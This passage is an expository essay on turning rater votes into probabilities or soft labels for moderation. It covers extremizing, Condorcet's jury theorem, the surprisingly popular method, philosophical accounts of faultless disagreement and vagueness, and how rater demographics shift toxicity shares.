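When an event is rare, pushing the average toward the nearer of 0 and 1 can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 1% of posts of a certain kind make false claims, and two raters with separate evidence each put the probability for one post at 10%. Each rater's evidence has multiplied the odds by 11, from 1/99 to 1/9. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 121/99, or a probability of 55%. Pushing the average toward 0 would take it below 10%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) therefore pushes the average away from the prior.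 *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl et al., 2017) also measures extremeness from the base rate, and considers when to pull an average back toward it.

Extremizing is risky when people share evidence, because moving their combined probability far toward 0 or 1 counts the same evidence several times. Researchers usually choose the extremizing power that worked best on past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that this adds a free parameter. A power that suits analysts with different sources may be far too high for raters who have all read the same page of search results.

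### What more raters can and cannot fix

The best-known demonstration that a crowd can find a fact used estimates, not votes. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) studied a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where competitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. He took the middle estimate from 787 legible cards, because a majority would consider any other too high or too low. It was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the actual weight of 1,198. Half of the individual guesses were more than 3.7% below the middle estimate or more than 2.4% above it.

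Galton's table also shows that the share of a crowd that agrees with a claim can have little to do with the probability that the claim is true. About 70% of the guesses were above 1,174 pounds, so if the organizers had asked only whether the ox would weigh more than that, roughly 70% would presumably have said yes. The share would have been 95% for a threshold of 1,074 pounds and 30% for 1,230 pounds. These shares reflect where each threshold fell among the guesses. A narrow majority would have been wrong about whether the ox would exceed 1,200 pounds, even though the median guess was very close to the true weight.

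The median works when some people guess too high and others too low. Galton noted that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory", and the prize gave people a reason to do their best. But if the competitors had all used a rule of thumb that overestimated every ox by 100 pounds, the median would have been about 100 pounds too high, and collecting more guesses wouldn't have corrected it.

The classic result on votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55% of the time, then with 101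 voters the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters more than 99.9%.

The chance that a majority will be right, calculated before anyone votes, can differ greatly from the chance that it is right once it has given a particular answer. Suppose 1% of posts make false claims, and eleven raters judge each post independently, each with an accuracy of 0.7. The majority judges about 92% of posts correctly. But when it calls a claim false, the claim is false only about 11% of the time, because the 8% of true claims it wrongly calls false far outnumber the false claims.

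Independence is the harder premise to meet. Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but according to the encyclopedia, their votes can still share causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or even the same hot room. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so others are more likely to be wrong too.

Considering each set of circumstances separately may restore independence, since voters who have all seen the same misleading article may err independently given that article. But most of those voters may be wrong, which violates the other premise. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that requires voters only to be well informed more often than they are misled. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but their probability of being right approaches a limit below 1. That limit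 is the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

Suppose that 80% of posts are easy, with raters right 80% of the time, and 20% are misleading, with raters right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 70%, as before. A huge panel would be right about the easy posts and wrong about the misleading ones, so it would be right 80% of the time. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 70% average would give the incorrect result that the panel is almost never wrong.

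The probability for a single post changes even more. If both kinds of post are equally likely to make true or false claims, seven votes of "false" out of ten give a probability of 75%, not 97%. With 70 votes out of 100, the probability that the claim is false falls to 19%. A hundred raters measure the share precisely enough to show that it is too low for an easy false claim, which would get about 80 votes of "false", and fits a misleading true claim, which would get about 70. The larger panel gives the site strong evidence that the majority is wrong, but only because the site knew what share to expect from each kind of post.

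### The surprisingly popular answer

Sites rarely know what share of votes to expect, but raters may have some idea. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The researchers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

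The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also know that many others will get it wrong. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

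Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, in a model with ideal reasoners. For Philadelphia, people start with odds of 7 to 5 in favor of yes. They know that 20 in 21 people will vote yes if yes is correct, and that two in three will if it is wrong. For Columbia, they start with odds of 2 to 1 against yes, and they expect two in three people to vote yes if it is correct and one in six if it is wrong.

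Someone who votes yes about Philadelphia has odds of (7 × 20/21) to (5 × 2/3), or 2 to 1, and so is two-thirds sure. This person expects a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%. The same calculation for the other voters gives:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
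| Yes share that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers. So no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational raters. Bayes' rule avoids this problem only by also using the prior and information about how people vote when each answer is true.

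The predictions supply some of that information. People vote for an answer when their evidence favors it, and such evidence is more common when the answer is true. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were false. Each person predicts an average of those two shares, weighted by how likely they think each case is, so on average people underestimate the vote for the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for questions with two answers, provided that not everyone votes correctly.

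They also simulated questions of this kind with randomly drawn priors and voting patterns. Majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, and majorities of 55% were barely better than chance, so the share of votes was a fair guide to the probability of the fact in the simulation. But this result follows from how the simulation draws its questions, and a site's posts might have a very different mixture of easy and misleading claims.

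### Experimental results

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Over 490 items, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than voting weighted by confidence.

Dealers and other professionals who priced artworks knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority vote of the panel had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method helped by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

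The state capital questions suited the method unusually well because each named the state's largest city, which can mislead people who know only that the city is large. The method made 48% fewer errors than the majority on these questions. The total of 490 counts the same 50 capitals three times and the same 90 artworks twice, with different groups of people. On general knowledge questions, the method made 14% fewer errors than the majority, even though the researchers had picked questions that the majority got wrong about half the time. People mostly predicted that votes on these questions would split nearly evenly, so the method had few chances to overrule the majority.

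Predicting future events is harder, because there may be no informed minority. Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied the method to the 256 regular-season games of the 2017 National Football League season and first reported 174 correct predictions. Their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects a coding error and reduces this to 170, slightly fewer than the majority choice of the same self-described experts got right. A small difference can mislead the method. In one game, only 22% of the participants picked the Cleveland Browns, but on average they had expected 20%, so the method picked the Browns, who lost.

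Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further tests and registered their plans in advance. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts for comparison:

| Events | Raters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
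| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| 216 football games | Best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| 110 election races | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games | All participants, mostly recruited from fan forums | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

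The method beat the majority in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but by only 2.5 to 6.5 events, which could easily be chance. It did worse among all the students and among people who merely called themselves experts. This fits the theory, which requires some raters to know something that others don't and to realize it. If all the raters share the same false belief, nobody casts the surprising votes.

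The method also gives only an answer, without a probability that the answer is correct. A developer who used it to label posts would get a 1 or a 0 for each post and would still have to estimate how often those labels are wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to ranking several items. Predicting how often people will choose each possible order soon becomes impractical, since five items have 120 orders, so the extension asks people to predict only a single top item or a single ranking.

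### If there is no fact to recover

All of these methods assume that one answer is correct whatever the raters think. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. The assumption is safe for the weight of an ox or the cause of malaria but doubtful for whether a joke is offensive. A critic could fairly object that the methods don't test the assumption, since they produce an output whether or not it holds.

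If we assume each rater is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule turns seven votes out of ten into a 97% probability that the joke is offensive. But without a correct answer, raters can't be right or wrong, so the 97% isn't the probability of anything. Galton's median is also just the middle opinion in that case, and Condorcet's majority is just the more common one. Extremizing the average opinion makes it look more certain than the raters are.

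Dawid and Skene's method can produce probabilities that show no sign of the raters' disagreement. Suppose ten raters judge 100 jokes. Seven of them find the same 50 offensive, and the other three object to only 20 of those. The model fits these votes best by treating the seven as always right and the three as missing 60% of offensive jokes. It then gives each of the 30 disputed jokes a probability of 1 of being offensive. A soft label would be 0.7, which records that three in ten raters didn't object. The method infers the standard that best explains the votes, and Han and colleagues aptly call what their own version infers "consensus categories".

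The surprisingly popular method picks the opinion whose popularity people underestimate. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive and people predict 20%, the method labels it offensive. A site could learn from this that more readers object than it had thought, but the result is no reason to believe that the other 70% are wrong. Prelec and colleagues nevertheless list judging artistic merit as a possible use of the method.

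A site can sometimes supply the missing fact itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a standard people have constructed can make answers correct or incorrect, as long as they settle it before the vote. For example, if a site's rules define a post as harmful when it reveals a private person's home address, raters can be right or wrong about whether a post does so, and their votes are evidence. If the rules forbid harmful posts without defining them, the site first has to decide what would make a rater's answer wrong.

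## What the share measures when there may be no fact

Whether a rater's answer can be wrong depends on what the raters disagree about. Raters asked whether a comment is harmful may disagree about what it will do to people, which is a question of fact; about how bad an effect has to be to count as harm, which is vague; or about what people may fairly say to one another, which is a value judgement. Any of these disagreements can produce the same share.

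### One split with three possible causes

Suppose a comment on a fitness forum advises readers to consume only water for five days to look slim at a wedding, and seven of ten raters call it harmful. The raters might disagree about a fact. Perhaps all ten would call the comment harmful if they believed that such fasts put many people in hospital, but only seven believe this.

The raters might instead agree about the effects and disagree about where harm begins. Suppose all ten expect readers who follow the advice to feel weak and dizzy for a few days and then recover. Seven count this as harm, and three think it is too slight to count.

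Or the raters might agree that the effects are serious but disagree about values. Three think adults who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the result, so they don't call the comment harmful. The other seven think it is wrong to encourage the risk, even if readers freely choose to take it.

The soft label is 0.7 in every case, but the disagreement would have to be resolved differently in each. Hospital records could settle the question of fact. The site could settle where harm begins by ruling that any effect lasting more than a day counts as harm, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that giving a vague word a precise meaning replaces the question with one that only sounds the same. Neither records nor a definition would settle who is responsible for a risk that someone chooses to take.

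Real splits probably have a mix of causes. Perhaps one of the three who said no underestimates the danger, another has a high bar for harm, and the third has different values. Telling all ten raters about the danger would then raise the share to 0.8, and the other two would still say no.

### Whether a disagreement can be faultless

When people disagree about values or taste, it is natural to say that nobody has made a mistake. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them enough, and neither would improve her view by changing it. Not every disagreement about taste is faultless, since someone comparing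 the looks of two film stars may have forgotten what one of them looked like.

A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Ana believes the fasting comment is harmful and Ben believes it is not.

1. If the comment is harmful, Ben believes something untrue.
2. If the comment is not harmful, Ana believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
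4. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, gives a version of the argument that does not assume the comment must be either harmful or not harmful. Replying that it is neither, because there is no fact of the matter, therefore does not block the argument. Assume that neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken. If the comment were harmful, Ben would be mistaken, so it is not harmful. But then Ana is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires only a single claim that Ana accepts and Ben rejects.

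Anyone who thinks raters can differ without any of them being wrong must therefore reject a step of the argument or deny that the raters are judging the same claim. That choice affects what a share of 0.7 can mean.

### Realism

Realists accept the argument and conclude that Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. If seven of ten raters call the comment harmful, either those seven are wrong or the other three are. For realists, the share is only evidence about whether the comment is harmful, as it was for the claim that a vitamin cures malaria.

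But for value judgements, a site can't measure its raters' accuracy, because it has no agreed answers to check them against. If raters are right 70% of the time, the seven votes make harm 97% likely, but if they are right only 30% of the time, the same votes make it only 3% likely. A realist can say there is a correct probability given the evidence, but has no obvious way to calculate it.

Kölbel objects that realism doesn't explain why people treat some disagreements differently from others. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that someone has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

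A more moderate realist replies that both people can be blameless, because they considered the evidence and reasoned well, even though one of them has a false belief. A site that took this view could regard the three dissenters as careful raters whose labels may still be wrong. Kölbel finds this puzzling too, because it is unclear how people who miss no evidence and make no error in reasoning could arrive at a false belief. If the evidence wasn't good enough, they should have withheld judgement.

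Wright once defended a position between realism and faultlessness, based on intuitionistic logic. In that logic, if two people who disagree aren't both free of mistakes, it doesn't follow that one of them is mistaken. An onlooker could therefore decline to say that any of the ten votes is wrong. Wright now considers this inadequate because it doesn't help the raters themselves. A rater who calls the comment harmful still seems committed to thinking that those who deny it are mistaken.

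### Contextualism

Contextualists say that Ana and Ben are not contradicting each other. On this view, "harmful" is like "nearby", whose meaning depends on where the speaker is. Ana means that the comment is harmful by her standard, Ben means that it is not harmful by his, and both can be right. The ten raters are answering ten different questions, and 0.7 is the fraction of them by whose standard the comment is harmful. We can still use their votes to predict what the next rater will say, but the votes are not evidence about whether the comment is harmful by some further standard.

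The interpretation changes if the standard belongs to a group. Kölbel lists versions of contextualism in which a judgement refers to the speaker's own preference, the standard of their group, or the standard of experts their society recognizes. If the standard is the forum's, all the forum's members are answering the same question, and a newcomer who doesn't know how they talk to one another can get it wrong. The votes are then evidence about the forum's standard, and seven out of ten might be strong evidence.

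The usual objection to contextualism is that it makes the disagreement disappear. If Ana says "I'm hungry" and Ben says "I'm not," they don't disagree, but they do seem to disagree about the comment. Dan López de Sa, a contextualist, replies that each speaker presupposes that the other shares their standard, and that these presuppositions conflict. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, answers that the conflict is then no longer about the claims the speakers believe. Palmira also cites other critics, who say that López de Sa's reply doesn't cover disagreements outside a conversation. Raters are an example, since they often work alone and never learn what the others answered.

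Contextualism also has trouble with people who change their minds. Kölbel imagines someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better, studies some paintings on Tuesday and no longer believes it on Wednesday. On Wednesday, this person would naturally say that Monday's belief was false, even though they did prefer Matisse on Monday. If the belief was only about their preference, it can't have been false. Similarly, a rater might call a joke harmless, read replies from people it hurt, and conclude that the first answer was a mistake. A contextualist who ties "harmful" to the rater's standard at the time has to count both answers as correct.

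### Relativism

Kölbel's own solution changes the third step of the argument. In his version, a belief is a mistake if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, but not if it is untrue only from someone else's. Unlike in contextualism, Ana and Ben judge the same claim, but it is true from her perspective and false from his. Kölbel compares this to the view that a tensed claim such as "it is raining" can be true at noon and false an hour later without any change in its content.

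For a relativist, 0.7 is the fraction of raters from whose perspective the comment is harmful, as long as all ten judged correctly by their own standards. But a rater who would object to anything that puts people in hospital, and doesn't know that fasting can do so, would be wrong by their own standards to vote "not harmful". The probability that the comment is harmful is also undefined until someone specifies a perspective. If the facts are known and nobody has made a mistake, it is 1 from Ana's perspective and 0 from Ben's.

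Wright argues that relativism doesn't make the disagreement faultless either. The three no votes are incorrect from Ana's perspective and the other seven are incorrect from Ben's, so nobody's perspective makes all ten correct. All ten can be correct if we assess each vote from the perspective of the rater who cast it, but then the raters disagree no more than a person in New York who says the weather is hot and a person in Scotland who says it is cool.

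Relativism may also count too many disputes as faultless. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, compares a dispute over whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven with a dispute over whether *Three Blind Mice* is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. If each person's view fits their own standard of taste, a simple relativist has to call both disputes faultless, but hardly anyone would call the second one faultless.

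The problem is more serious for harm. Suppose a rater approves of driving a family out of its home and rates a message threatening that family as harmless. A relativist about harm would have to call this answer correct from the rater's perspective. Kölbel allows rules about which perspectives a person can have, so someone who reacts to anchovies in a certain way might not be able to judge correctly that they are tasty. But a rule that depends on people's own reactions would not exclude a rater who feels nothing for the family. Training on shares has the same weakness, because it gives every vote equal weight whatever standard the rater applied.

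Whichever theory is right, people in a faultless disagreement need not become less confident, as Wright points out. Other people's votes are a reason to change one's mind only if they might reveal a mistake. A rater who thought the fast was safe should reconsider after learning that seven of ten well-informed people think it is dangerous. But a rater who already knows the effects and believes that adults are responsible for the risks they take may learn from the vote only that this opinion is unpopular.

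### If judgements make a comment harmful

Votes might be part of what makes a comment harmful, rather than evidence about harm or reports of different standards. On a judgement-dependent account, a comment is harmful because enough people of a certain kind judge it to be. Suppose those people are a site's 100,000 readers and "enough" means more than half. If 70% of them would call a comment harmful, then the probability that it is harmful is 1, not 0.7.

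A site with only ten ratings still has to estimate whether more than half the population would call a comment harmful. If it considered every population share equally likely before seeing the ratings, seven yes votes out of ten give an 89% probability that the comment is harmful. If the threshold is two thirds of the population instead of half, the probability falls to 53%. So even if the population share determines whether a comment is harmful, the share of raters who say yes is not the probability that it is harmful.

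This account is plausible for some social matters. A hand gesture probably can't be rude in a country where nobody takes it that way. But the account gives terrible results for serious wrongs. Suppose a poll in a slaveholding town had asked the free citizens whether slavery harmed the people they enslaved, and 90% had said no. On this account, slavery would have been harmless until enough citizens changed their minds, and the first people in the town to condemn it would have been mistaken.

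The best reply is that the citizens were the wrong judges because they profited from slavery, had not experienced it, and left the enslaved people out of the poll. A better account would require judges who know the facts, have nothing to gain from the answer, and give weight to everyone affected. Baker develops a similar view about art from David Hume's essay on taste. Baker's view gives the verdicts of ideal critics a central role in determining aesthetic value and allows that some aesthetic claims are neither true nor false. One could likewise hold that a comment is neither harmful nor harmless if ideal judges would be divided about it.

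This reply handles the slavery example, but it makes the share much less important. Whether a comment is harmful now depends on what ideal judges would say, and nobody has polled them. The votes of ten people who happened to be online are again only evidence, at best, of what those judges would say. The defender must also describe the ideal judges without assuming the answer. If they count as ideal only because they recognize that slavery is harmful, their judgement can't be what makes it harmful.

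A more modest account would let votes decide only borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Stewart Shapiro, who thinks competent speakers have discretion over such cases. On his view, if someone is a borderline case of a child, one competent speaker can correctly call them a child, provided the audience doesn't resist, and another could describe them differently. Raters might then be able to decide whether a few days of dizziness count as harm, but not whether slavery does.

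The encyclopedia questions whether people treat borderline cases as a matter of discretion. A professor who prefers the spelling "judgment" will keep using it after learning that "judgement" is also acceptable. But a professor who says that Martha is a woman, then learns that Martha is younger than she looks and so only a borderline case, will withdraw the claim. If raters react the same way, a borderline comment should make them less sure of their answers, and a confident vote either way would be unwarranted.

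### Vague words and the heap of wheat

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and this leads to an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of wheat never seems to stop it from being a heap. But if we keep removing grains, we end up with a single grain, which is not a heap. The same puzzle arises if someone softens an insult very slightly, again and again, until it is harmless.

The French mathematician Émile Borel treated the puzzle statistically in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that asking whether a vague word applies is a badly put question if the answer has to be yes or no. Speakers apply such words differently, so he used probability to describe their use. The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with thresholds for "tall" that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If each speaker has one of these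 thresholds and calls a man tall when he exceeds it, the shares are:

| Height | Share who call the man tall |
|---|---|
| 170 cm | 2% |
| 175 cm | 16% |
| 180 cm | 50% |
| 185 cm | 84% |
| 190 cm | 98% |
| 195 cm | 99.9% |

A man of about 182.6 cm gets 70%. The share rises smoothly with height, so no single centimeter makes men tall.

In *Vagueness*, Black (1937) also describes a vague word by how consistently its users apply it to different things. Black notes in a footnote that, on a frequency theory of probability, this consistency could be read as the probability that the word is applied to a given thing. A statement like "this comment is harmful" would then be a statement of probability with the number left out. That probability is close to the next-rater probability.

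Vagueness can also make people inconsistent with themselves. Black cites the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that a speaker might take a vague statement to cover a case on one day and not on another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle and also contradict their own earlier answers. Some of the raters who changed their answers about hateful texts may have been unsure where the word "hateful" stops applying, rather than careless.

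Some philosophers and logicians instead hold that truth comes in degrees, so that "he is tall" might be 0.7 true. Filippone, La Rosa and Tabacchi write in *Max Black and a Logic of Vagueness* that Black's work probably inspired Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets, in which things belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. But Black later objected to adding values between true and false, because each new value creates another boundary. If an exact line between tall and not tall is absurd, one between 0.70 true and 0.71 true seems no better.

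Epistemicists think an exact line separates tall men from the rest, although nobody can know where it is. A value of 0.7 could be the probability that a man is above the line, but the share of speakers who call him tall needn't equal that probability. If usage fixes the line at the height where half of all speakers apply the word, a man of 182.6 cm is definitely tall, even though 30% of speakers deny it. Many philosophers find such a line incredible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that no rational person could fear having just crossed the threshold of old age.

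### Two shares of 0.5

A share can't be a degree of truth, because the shares for two judgements don't determine the share for both together. Suppose five of ten raters call a comment rude and five call it threatening. The share for "rude and threatening" is 0.5 if the same five raters said both, 0.2 if only two raters did, and 0 if none did. In general, if the two shares are a and b, the share for both is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b).

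The most common rule for degrees of truth gives "both" the lower of the two values and "either" the higher. The table compares the results when "rude" and "threatening" each have a value of 0.5:

| What the 0.5 stands for | Rude and threatening | Rude or threatening | Rude and not rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0, if raters are consistent |
| Degree of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
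| Probability of being past an unknown line | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |

A different rule for degrees of truth would not solve the problem. Any rule that uses only the two values must give one answer for 0.5 and 0.5, but the share of raters who found the comment both rude and threatening can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how many raters the two groups have in common. For the same reason, a developer who kept only the separate shares can't work out how many raters found the comment both.

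A defender of degrees of truth could accept all this and say that a comment may be half rude whatever raters think. The rule for "both" has some appeal when the uncertainty comes from vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen Schiffer's example of Ned, who is borderline old and borderline bald. Schiffer argues that we should be as confident that Ned is both old and bald as we are that he is old, or that he is bald. But if we add the precise claim that Ned has an even number of hairs, we should be less confident in the combination. Judgements of harm often combine vague and factual claims in this way, so a single rule for degrees of truth is unlikely to suit them.

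People are not always consistent about borderline cases either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that people say "both" as readily as "neither" about such cases. If some raters would call a comment both rude and not rude, the share who agree with that contradiction would be above 0.

### How many people object and how severe the harm is

Shares might still rank comments by harmfulness even if 0.7 is not a degree of truth, as long as raters agree on the order and differ only in how harmful a comment must be before they label it harmful.

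The share would still be a distorted scale. In the table of heights, going from 180 to 185 cm raises the share by 34 percentage points, but going from 190 to 195 cm raises it by only about 2. Similarly, almost everyone will object to both a very harmful comment and one that is far worse, so the two comments will have nearly equal shares. The share also depends on how much people's cutoffs vary. If the standard deviation of the cutoffs for "tall" were 10 cm instead of 5, the share for a man of 185 cm would fall from 84% to 69%.

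The share can also put comments in the wrong order. Suppose 100 people rate two messages to a town councillor. One reads, "That's a damn stupid idea," and 80 raters call it toxic. The other, from a stranger, reads, "Lovely house. I see your daughter walks home alone." Only 55 call this toxic, because the other 45 take it for clumsy small talk. The raters also score severity from 0 to 10. Those who object to the swearing give it a 2, those who recognize the threat give it a 9, and everyone else gives a 0.

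| Message | Share who call it toxic | Average severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Mild swearing | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Veiled threat | 0.55 | 4.95 |

By share, the swearing looks more toxic. By average severity, the threat is about three times as bad.

A model learns from the votes that people actually cast, not from those the 45 raters might have cast if they had known that the stranger had been following the girl. With that knowledge, they would all have called the message toxic, which would have raised its share to 1 and put the two messages in the right order. But shares of 1 and 0.8 would still hide most of the difference in severity, since the threat would average 9 and the swearing only 1.6.

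More information doesn't always lead raters to agree on which comments are more harmful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that words such as "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them. "Harmful" is similar, because the severity of an injury, its likelihood and the number of people affected may all matter. Suppose one comment has a small chance of leading to a reader's death, and another is certain to humiliate a thousand people. Raters who agree on these facts may still disagree about which comment is worse. They then have no common scale on which to set their bars for calling a comment harmful, and more of them may call one comment harmful even though more of them consider the other worse.

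## How the choice of raters and of the question changes the share

A site that uses the share only to forecast what people will say still has to decide which people to ask and how to word the question. Either choice can change the share a great deal for the same comment.

### One comment and many populations

Suppose 20% of group A and 80% of group B would call a comment harmful. A company hires raters from a pool that is 90% group A and 10% group B, so the share of the pool who would call the comment harmful is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26. If the company gives the two groups equal weight, the share is 0.5. If group B has weight w, the share is 0.2 + 0.6w, so the company can get any share from 0.2 to 0.8 by changing the mix of raters.

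Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretations of probability, explains it with his own chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the fraction who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes. Frequencies therefore give him a probability relative to each class, but no single probability independent of class. Similarly, the share of raters who agree about a comment is different among a news site's readers than among its moderators.

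Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects other theories of probability besides frequentism, and that we should treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of a yes given that the rater is a random reader of the site is a definite number, and so is the probability given that the rater is a random moderator. The problem arises when someone leaves out the condition, as Google did when it described a Perspective score as the number of people in ten who would find a comment toxic.

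Stating the condition makes each number clear, but a site still has to choose which number to act on. A traditional rule is to use the narrowest class with good statistics. This is sensible for predicting one known person's answer. If the next rater is 70 years old, the share among 70-year-olds is probably a better guide than the share among all adults. But a site that sets one policy for all its readers isn't trying to predict any one reader's answer. If it kept narrowing the class, it would end up with a single reader, whose share is 0 or 1 if they never change their answer.

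A company can reweight its ratings to estimate the share in a different population. If 30% of its site's readers belong to group B, it can give that group a weight of 0.3 and estimate that 38% of readers would object. But the ratings don't show whether readers are the right people to ask. A company that wants to predict complaints needs the 0.38, while one that gives extra weight to the people a comment targets might want a number closer to 0.8.

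Reweighting can make the share depend heavily on a few raters. If the company hires ten raters and only one is from group B, weighting the groups equally gives that person half of the total weight. Suppose two of the nine raters from group A say yes. The weighted share is then 0.61 if the rater from group B says yes and 0.11 if not. Reweighting also assumes that the members of group B who do rating work judge comments as other members do. This may be false, since people choose whether to do this work.

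### Who flags more comments

Kumar and colleagues measured differences between groups by asking 17,280 US residents to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in sets of 20. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The participants also answered questions about their backgrounds, opinions and experience of harassment.

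On 85% of the comments, the five raters did not all choose the same point on the scale. This overstates the conflict, because four ratings of "Not at all toxic" and one of "Slightly toxic" count as disagreement. Even if every rater had a 70% chance of choosing the same point, there would be at least one different rating about 83% of the time. The comments were also unusually divisive. Kumar and colleagues took half of them from those with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, because a pilot had shown that people disagreed most about comments with middling to fairly high scores.

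They describe disagreement as widespread on 7.5% of the comments, those whose ratings, numbered from 0 to 4, had a variance of at least 3. But four ratings of "Not at all toxic" and one of "Extremely toxic" have a variance of 3.2, so some of these comments may have had a single dissenter.

To compare groups, Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as flagged if a rater called it "Moderately toxic" or higher. They then estimated how much each trait changes the odds that a rater flags a comment when the other traits stay the same. The last column of the table converts their results into shares, assuming that 30% of the comparison group would flag a comment.

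| Trait | Comparison group | Odds multiplied by | Share who flag the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school education | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
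| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Opinions mattered about as much as most demographic traits. People who held the sender most responsible for dealing with toxic comments had 0.62 times the odds of flagging one, compared with people who held bystanders most responsible.

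Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been harassed empathize with other targets, and that people who often see harassment get used to it. The survey can't confirm either explanation. Participants reported their experiences after rating the comments, so the ratings may also have influenced what they reported.

### How much a rater's background explains

These differences between groups are small compared with the differences between individuals. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+. If 41% of them and 30% of the others flag a comment, the share in the whole pool is 32%, and giving the two groups equal weight raises it only to 36%. Group membership would account for less than 1% of the variance in answers.

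That calculation averages over many comments, which can hide large differences on particular ones. LGBTQ+ raters might be far more likely than others to flag an insult aimed at gay people but no more likely to flag one about someone's driving. Two groups could even flag the same number of comments but object to different ones. If a site reweights its raters, its average share may therefore change little even if the share for a few comments changes a lot.

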